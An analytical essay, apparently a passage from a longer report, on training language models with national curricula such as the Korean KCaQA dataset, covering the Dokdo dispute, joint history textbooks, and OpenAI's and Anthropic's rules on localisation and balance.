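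KCaQA is drawn from this softer curriculum but shares little of its tone. The curriculum's overview for the fifth and sixth years of primary school lists Dokdo's geographical features and history. In KCaQA these became a request to explain "why Dokdo belongs to South Korea, both geographically and historically". Schools do teach that conclusion, but the request to argue for it came from a model. KCaQA's published instructions include nothing like the new warning against anti-Japanese feeling.

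Textbooks on both sides are also selective. A 2019 South Korean primary textbook gave 12 of its 170 pages to Dokdo, two more than it gave to reunification, according to the Japanese foreign policy institute JIIA. It didn't mention the 1951 San Francisco Peace Treaty, on which Japan relies heavily. *The Abe Government and the 2014 Screening* describes a 2014 rule that requires Japanese textbooks to give the government's view enough weight. Some publishers had to add the words "Japan's inherent territory" to their high school textbooks to pass the March 2025 review, according to Asia Business Daily's *Announcement of Japanese High School Textbook Review*.

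Even so, Japanese authors have found some freedom within the rules. Asia Pacific Memo quotes a middle school history book, written by a group of teachers, that says the Japanese cabinet included Takeshima in Shimane prefecture in January 1905. That statement is true whoever owns the islets. A model could use many statements like it, and a Korean reader would only want to add that Japan was then increasing its control over Korea.

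### Answers that drift with the language

Although KCaQA was meant to give the Korean position in every language, some of its Japanese answers changed sides. They wrote only "Takeshima", or only "Sea of Japan". Yoo and colleagues distinguish these cases from harmless adaptation, such as using the abbreviation for Japan's education ministry where a Korean text would use its own. (Even that could mislead a reader, since the two ministries are different bodies.)

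This is probably because "Takeshima" is the ordinary name in Japanese text, so a model writing Japanese will tend to produce it unless something stops it. It doesn't mean that the model has adopted Japanese values, since changing the language doesn't reliably bring a model closer to the morality of its speakers. Farid and colleagues traced more than 26,000 responses back to the training text and found that only about 3 per cent of the wording was copied directly, but that the kinds of text most closely related to the responses varied with the language. A model can pick up a place name from such text much more easily than it can pick up a community's morality.

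Average scores can hide this kind of slip. Human reviewers gave a sample of KCaQA's Japanese pairs 9.51 out of 10 for cultural appropriateness, well above the 8.73 for English, even though the rubric required "Dokdo". Most questions aren't about the islets, so a model can contradict its source on the most sensitive topic and still score very well overall.

Whether the drift is a fault depends on the answer's purpose. A Japanese reader may not recognise "Dokdo" in an answer that uses only the Korean name, but an answer that uses only the Japanese name leaves out that the name is disputed. Xinhua's report gives both names and the country that uses each. This approach works in any language, and neither ministry had to approve it.

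### Combining curricula

A developer might hope to avoid choosing between curricula by training a model on several at once. Suppose the training data contain k answers that give South Korea's case for the islets and j answers that give Japan's, all to the same question in the same language. Fine-tuning reduces the average error on the examples, and the error is lowest when

p(South Korea's case) = k / (k + j)

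Trained on 200 Korean answers and 100 Japanese ones, the model would give South Korea's case about two times in three and Japan's otherwise. Each user would get one confident answer, and none would learn that there is a dispute. The proportions would depend on how much each ministry wrote about the islets. If the Korean answers were in Korean and the Japanese ones in Japanese, the model would learn to tell each side what its own government says.

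Keeping only what the curricula share avoids the contradiction, but it may leave nothing on the questions that matter most, as Lebanon's attempts to produce a unified history curriculum show. The 1989 agreement that set the terms for ending the country's civil war called for unified textbooks in history and civic education. The government issued new curricula for the other subjects in 1997 but did not issue one for history until 2000. In 2001 the education minister, Abdel Rahim Mrad, stopped the new history books because a lesson for young children listed the Arabs among the conquerors who had come and gone. Some Lebanese Christians trace their nation back to the ancient Phoenicians and would see little wrong with that, but to many Muslims the lesson described their own ancestors as foreigners. Another attempt failed in 2012, partly over how to describe the 2005 protests that helped drive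 out Syrian troops.

Three decades after Lebanon's civil war, the country's official history curriculum was still the one from around 1970, which ends in the 1940s. Schools, many of them run by religious communities, choose their own books, so children learn different accounts of the country's history. A developer who applied CuCu there would get no questions about the civil war, and the model's answers on it would come from its earlier training. Taking a stance from one community's schoolbooks would be worse. Some Lebanese history teachers have given up on a single account and teach pupils to compare conflicting sources, an approach a model could also take.

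France and Germany produced a joint history textbook, which pupils at a youth parliament in Berlin had proposed in 2003. Its three volumes appeared between 2006 and 2011, with the same content in French and German. Where the two countries disagreed, such as on the role of the United States after 1945, the textbook presents both views instead of seeking a compromise.

Germany and Poland took longer to produce a joint textbook. Historians from West Germany and communist Poland set up a commission in 1972 with UNESCO's support, and in 1976 they published recommendations for textbooks in both countries. The joint textbook's four volumes came out between 2016 and 2020.

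Several things made these agreements possible. Germany had accepted its guilt for the war, and its borders were settled by the time the joint books appeared. French and German historians had been meeting to discuss textbooks since the 1930s. The governments wanted the projects to succeed, and no school had to use the results, so nobody risked losing control of what their children learned.

Agreement still required compromises. The recommendations of 1976 left out the 1939 pact in which Hitler and Stalin agreed to divide Poland, because Polish historians couldn't discuss it freely under a government allied to Moscow. Many West Germans also thought the recommendations were too mild about the expulsion of Germans from Poland after the war. The Franco-German book had to suit France's national curriculum and those of sixteen German states, and mainly bilingual classes used it. When France changed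 its curriculum, the volumes no longer fitted it well. Agreement between two countries can also leave out a third. Algerians had no part in writing the Franco-German volume on the decades in which they won independence from France.

For a developer, such a book is still a better source on the shared past than either country's curriculum alone, because historians from each side have had the chance to remove claims the other could disprove. It also gives a model an example to copy where its authors disagree.

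Japan and South Korea have no equivalent. Historians from the two countries met in two rounds with their governments' backing between 2002 and 2010, but they published separate papers rather than a common account. Scholars, teachers and activists from Japan, South Korea and China produced a joint history in 2005, but no government commissioned it. A developer who insists on official approval would have to exclude that book and use the Japanese and South Korean curricula, which contradict each other.

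## Limits on the authority of a curriculum

A developer can give a curriculum limited authority over a model's answers. The model could name the curriculum as the source of a view, uphold certain facts and rights even when the curriculum contradicts them, follow it only in certain products, or present it alongside other sources. These limits address different problems, and a developer could adopt several at once.

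### Naming the source

The simplest restriction is to have the answer attribute a view to the national curriculum. KCaQA does the opposite. The instructions in *From National Curricula to Cultural Awareness* gave the answering models each learning outcome under a heading that included the words "DO NOT mention explicitly". Models revising a rejected answer also had to leave out any mention of curriculum materials. The researchers probably wanted the answers to sound natural, since few people cite learning outcomes in conversation.

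Someone using a model trained on this dataset can't tell that an answer follows a text written for schools, that the text dates from 2022, or that a ministry approved it. A researcher with the dataset can trace each training answer to its learning outcome. The model probably can't, because its training answers never name their source. If a user asks where a view comes from, the model's reply will be a guess.

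Attribution would also force developers to check what the curriculum contains. KCaQA's advanced answer on low birth rates recommends payments to encourage births, which the learning outcome doesn't mention. An honest version might read:

Under the Korean national curriculum, pupils explore how low birth rates, ageing and digital technology are changing daily life, but the curriculum doesn't recommend a policy. One proposal is for the government to pay people who have children, but Koreans disagree about whether this works.

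The model would be making a false statement if it credited the payments to the curriculum. A developer who applied this rule to the whole dataset would probably find that much of the advice in it has no official source.

Some statements shouldn't have an attribution. "South Korea's curriculum teaches that North Korea invaded in June 1950" is true, but it makes a well-documented fact sound like South Korea's opinion. Under Wikipedia's neutrality policy, editors should say whose opinion they are reporting and state undisputed facts directly.

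Attribution also doesn't prevent a model from leaving out important facts. A model could credit every sentence about Korean democracy to the curriculum and never mention the May 18 uprising. Naming an official source may even make people less critical of a view, as an authoritative source did with the models in *The Culture Within*.

### OpenAI's rules on localisation

A floor of facts and human rights would set limits that no local source could override. OpenAI adopted a version of this in the localisation policy it published in February 2026. For every deployment, including those it builds with governments, OpenAI rules out severe harms such as persecution and mass surveillance, as well as manipulation and "eroding participation in civic processes". For products it offers directly to consumers, such as ChatGPT, it adds that localisation "cannot change the substance or balance of facts presented".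 ChatGPT must also flag and explain anything the law requires it to leave out, without revealing the content.

Suppose a South Korean regulator ordered OpenAI to remove North Korean state media's account of the Korean War, citing the National Security Act, which punishes praise of the North. A user who asked how North Korea explains the war would learn that material had been removed and under which law. That is much better than a silent omission, but she still wouldn't know what the North claims, so the removal would still change the balance of the answer.

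The Model Spec, OpenAI's public rules for how its models should behave, makes this exception explicit. The edition of 27 October 2025 states that localisation "(except as it relates to legal compliance)" should never override any principle above the level of a guideline (OpenAI, 2025). The corresponding sentence in the February policy leaves out the words in brackets, although the rule about omissions shows that OpenAI still expects to obey such laws. The exception matters because a ministry that can't get its stance into ChatGPT by asking might get it there through legislation. If the law also banned the notice to users, OpenAI would have to break the law, break its promise to give that notice, or withdraw the product.

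The protection is weaker outside OpenAI's own consumer products. The Model Spec ranks developers' instructions above users' instructions and makes objectivity a user-level default. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that such a default shouldn't shift because of hints in a conversation, but that an explicit instruction can override it. A ministry that built its own assistant on an OpenAI model could therefore tell it to argue only the ministry's case. OpenAI encourages such developers to follow the stricter rules for its consumer products but doesn't require them to.

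OpenAI gives developers this freedom because, it says, those who restrict users too much will be "less competitive in an open market". That reasoning makes sense for a travel app, but not for a government that runs the only pensions office, because it has no competitors. OpenAI adds that people can always use its own products instead, but this helps only where ChatGPT is available.

The company has also promised never to use system messages, the instructions it adds to a conversation, to intentionally compromise objectivity in products like ChatGPT. Taken literally, this promise doesn't cover fine-tuning. The February policy does cover it for consumer products, because it limits localisation by any method. A model fine-tuned for a government's own use, as the version for the United Arab Emirates may be, could fall outside both, although the rules against persecution and manipulation would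 still apply.

The localisation rule protects facts, but the same policy says that AI should reflect "cultural norms and values". A model could give users in Seoul and Amsterdam the same facts but advise the one in Seoul to give more weight to her mother's wishes. The 2025 editions of the Model Spec cover some of this in their section on objectivity, which told models to give context on moral questions without taking a stance, except on clear violations of fundamental rights such as slavery. On international disputes, models were to start from the perspectives of the user's locale while making clear that others exist. Under that rule, a tourist from Seoul who asked about the 1910 annexation while in Osaka might read Japan's position first, but would also read South Korea's.

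A later update to the document, in August 2026, clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. That is relevant to questions like KCaQA's request to explain why Dokdo belongs to South Korea. A good reply could give South Korea's reasons, as the user asked, and mention that Japan also claims the islets.

A larger revision followed on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes a reorganisation around five values, including faithfulness to human intent, and honesty and transparency. One of the new defaults is to follow relevant social norms, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). This default could help a model advise someone on how to disagree politely with her father-in-law. But in a country where people avoid criticising the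 monarch, a developer could also treat it as a reason to leave such criticism out of the model's answers.

The October release note, reproduced in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, mentions new guidance on memory and personalisation but no change to the rules on localisation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and judged them similar in philosophy and practice. Still, OpenAI revised the Model Spec at least five times between September 2025 and October 2026, so although it can correct its floor quickly, it could also lower it quickly.

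### Anthropic's constitution on divided opinion

Anthropic relies more on the model's judgement. In the constitution for Claude, Askell and colleagues compare Claude's position to that of a judge, mediator or civil servant, who has to serve people on opposite sides of moral and political disputes. By default, Claude should give balanced information on contested questions and generally keep its opinions on heated political issues to itself. This restraint applies to questions on which informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is unclear. Where the evidence is clear, Claude should say so, even if some people won't like it. This distinction is close to the epistemic test of controversy, under which whether a question is controversial depends on the quality of the reasons for the competing views.

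The document defines good values as care and ethical motivation, together with the practical wisdom to apply them, rather than "a fixed set of 'correct' values". A model with good judgement could advise a Korean family about an ageing parent better than it could by following any rule. But nobody outside the company can easily predict how such a model will answer questions about the annexation, or show that an answer broke a commitment.

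Askell and colleagues acknowledge this drawback. They think firm rules work best when mistakes would be severe, when judgement may be unreliable, or when people would have an incentive to manipulate a model that lacked firm commitments. A government that wants a chatbot to repeat its account of a war seems a clear example of the last case. An official who hears that the company will use its judgement has good reason to keep pressing, whereas the company can cite a published rule when it refuses. A written minimum standard therefore seems better than judgement for disputes in which governments have a stake, though judgement seems better for personal advice.

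Anthropic's document has a gap similar to the one in OpenAI's. It covers the company's mainline, general-access models and says that some specialised models don't fully fit it. Governments are among the customers most likely to want a specialised model.

### Whether the floor is just another outsider's view

The obvious objection is that localisation was supposed to remove models' American lean, and a floor written in San Francisco puts it back. The American Anthropological Association raised much the same concern in 1947, when the United Nations was drafting the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, asking how the declaration could avoid being a statement of Western values. A critic today could add that the UN at least had delegates from many countries, while AI companies write their rules themselves.

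The objection is weak against a minimum requirement of factual accuracy. A country's fertility rate is the same whoever reports it, and a Korean user gains nothing from a local error. The bigger problem is that somebody has to check the facts. CuCu's judging model does not score factual accuracy. Its instructions mention incorrect context only for sensitive modern or historical topics, and a wrong fertility rate ended up in KCaQA. A requirement of "balance" is harder to defend as neutral, because deciding how much space each side deserves takes more than facts.

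Human rights need a different defence, and the best one is that governments all over the world have accepted them in treaties. Every member of the United Nations except the United States has ratified the Convention on the Rights of the Child, so it would be odd to call that treaty an American imposition. More than 170 states, including South Korea, Japan and Russia, are parties to the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. A developer who applies these treaties holds governments to commitments they made.

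The treaties also protect cultural difference. Under the children's convention, education should develop respect for a child's own cultural identity and language, for the values of the country where the child lives and any country the child comes from, and for other civilisations. This provision describes the Korean pupil in Osaka better than either country's curriculum does.

A floor based on treaties would rule out some official positions. The covenant requires states to prohibit propaganda for war, which is strong grounds for not letting a model repeat the justification that Russia's history textbook gives for invading Ukraine. The covenant also protects the freedom to seek and receive information across borders, so a government would need a good reason to keep another country's account of a dispute from its citizens.

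Ratifying a treaty does differ from approving a curriculum, because a treaty restricts what a government may do to its people, while a curriculum carries out what the government wants. But ratification can't prove that a population shares the treaty's values, because governments ratify treaties, and some never asked their people. North Korea is a party to the covenant and the children's convention. Some states also ratify with large reservations. Saudi Arabia joined the convention on discrimination against women on the condition that it need not observe any term that conflicts with Islamic law. China has signed the covenant but not ratified it, and the United Arab Emirates has done neither.

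The treaties also leave many disputes open. The covenant restricts the death penalty to the most serious crimes in countries that still have it, so a model could follow the covenant without opposing every execution. The covenant's text doesn't mention sexual orientation, but in 1994 the UN committee that monitors the covenant decided, in a case against Australia, that the ban on sex discrimination covers it. A developer who relied on that decision to restore "sexual minorities" to a Korean model's answers would have a respectable legal argument, but many governments reject the committee's reading.

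So the reply works best when the floor is low. The objection gets stronger as a developer adds more to that floor from contested interpretations or its own convictions.

### Tutors, public services and general assistants

A curriculum deserves more deference in some products than in others. Yoo and colleagues propose using KCaQA both for general models adapted to Korea and for "local civic and educational assistants". Using it for educational assistants is much easier to justify, because a state's authority over what schools teach doesn't extend to what adults hear.

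| Product | What the curriculum could decide | What it shouldn't decide |
| --- | --- | --- |
| School tutor | Topics, order, difficulty and what an exam expects | Whether a contested claim is true |
| Government service | Very little, since current laws and procedures matter more | The user's political views |
| General assistant | What the model reports that schools teach | The model's own stance |

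A tutor can follow the curriculum closely without asserting everything in it. If a pupil asks how to describe South Korea's political development since 1945, the tutor could explain that the course uses the term "liberal democracy", that examiners probably expect it, and that historians have objected to it. The pupil can then write the expected answer knowing that it isn't the only one.

A public service has less need for a curriculum. Someone applying for a pension wants this year's rules, which a text from 2022 can't provide. She also has no choice about using the service, and she isn't seeking the government's opinion.

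AI companies already vary their models' behaviour by age and by use. In December 2025 OpenAI added principles for users aged 13 to 17, which cover matters such as self-harm and dangerous activities but not political opinion. In November 2026 it released healthcare versions of its models that can search a dedicated index of medical evidence and cite what they find, according to Releasebot. A school tutor could search a curriculum in the same way and cite the relevant learning outcome. The developer wouldn't have to train the curriculum's stance into the model, and could replace the text as soon as the ministry issued a new one.

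Restricting how a stance is used is harder once it is in a public dataset. Yoo and colleagues released KCaQA and chose answering models whose licences let others train on the output, so any developer can use the dataset to build a general assistant for adults. The training experiment gives no evidence about tutoring, because it used only the answers written for adults. Pupils also ask general assistants homework questions, and a rule for school tutors doesn't apply there. Even a well-restricted tutor would still follow Japan's curriculum with the pupil in Osaka if her school chose it.

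### Several sources in one answer

A general assistant could search several sources and show the user where they disagree. The CuCu framework's designers say it can use other source materials, but they suggest this to represent a culture more fully, not to show conflict within it. The companies' rules about balance come closer to showing disagreement, but they don't require an answer to include a country's own institutions.

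Asked whether Korean schools should teach about sexual minorities, a model might answer:

South Koreans disagree about whether schools should cover the subject. The education ministry removed the term from a high school course in 2022, saying that controversial terms need public consensus first. The chair of the National Human Rights Commission called the removal a step backwards. In a 2018 survey, 78 per cent of middle school students thought schools should cover the subject.

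This answer names and dates its sources, and the user can see that two state bodies disagree. However, it includes a survey of pupils but none of parents, and it leaves out the churches that campaigned for the change, so the user could easily conclude that only the ministry opposed teaching the subject. Using several sources reduces the influence of each one, but whoever selects them still has a lot of influence over the impression the answer gives.

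Sources can also look more independent than they are. A curriculum, an approved textbook and a ministry's website may all repeat one official position, in which case citing all three supports a claim no better than citing one. A developer should therefore group sources by who controls them before comparing them. The factual floor is necessary here too. If a state textbook denies a massacre that courts and historians have documented, a model that lists the denial as one view among several would mislead the user.

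KCaQA's answers for young children have only two or three short sentences, which is enough to show a disagreement. For example, a model could tell an eight-year-old, "Korea and Japan both say these islands are theirs. Korean police live there now." The child can learn the reasons later.

The method works worst for people who have produced few sources of their own or whose sources are hard to find. If a user asks what Koreans in Kazakhstan think about reunification, a search will return the positions of the South and North Korean governments long before anything written by Koreans in Kazakhstan. The model should then tell the user that it has found no survey of this group and that neither government's position is evidence of what its members think.
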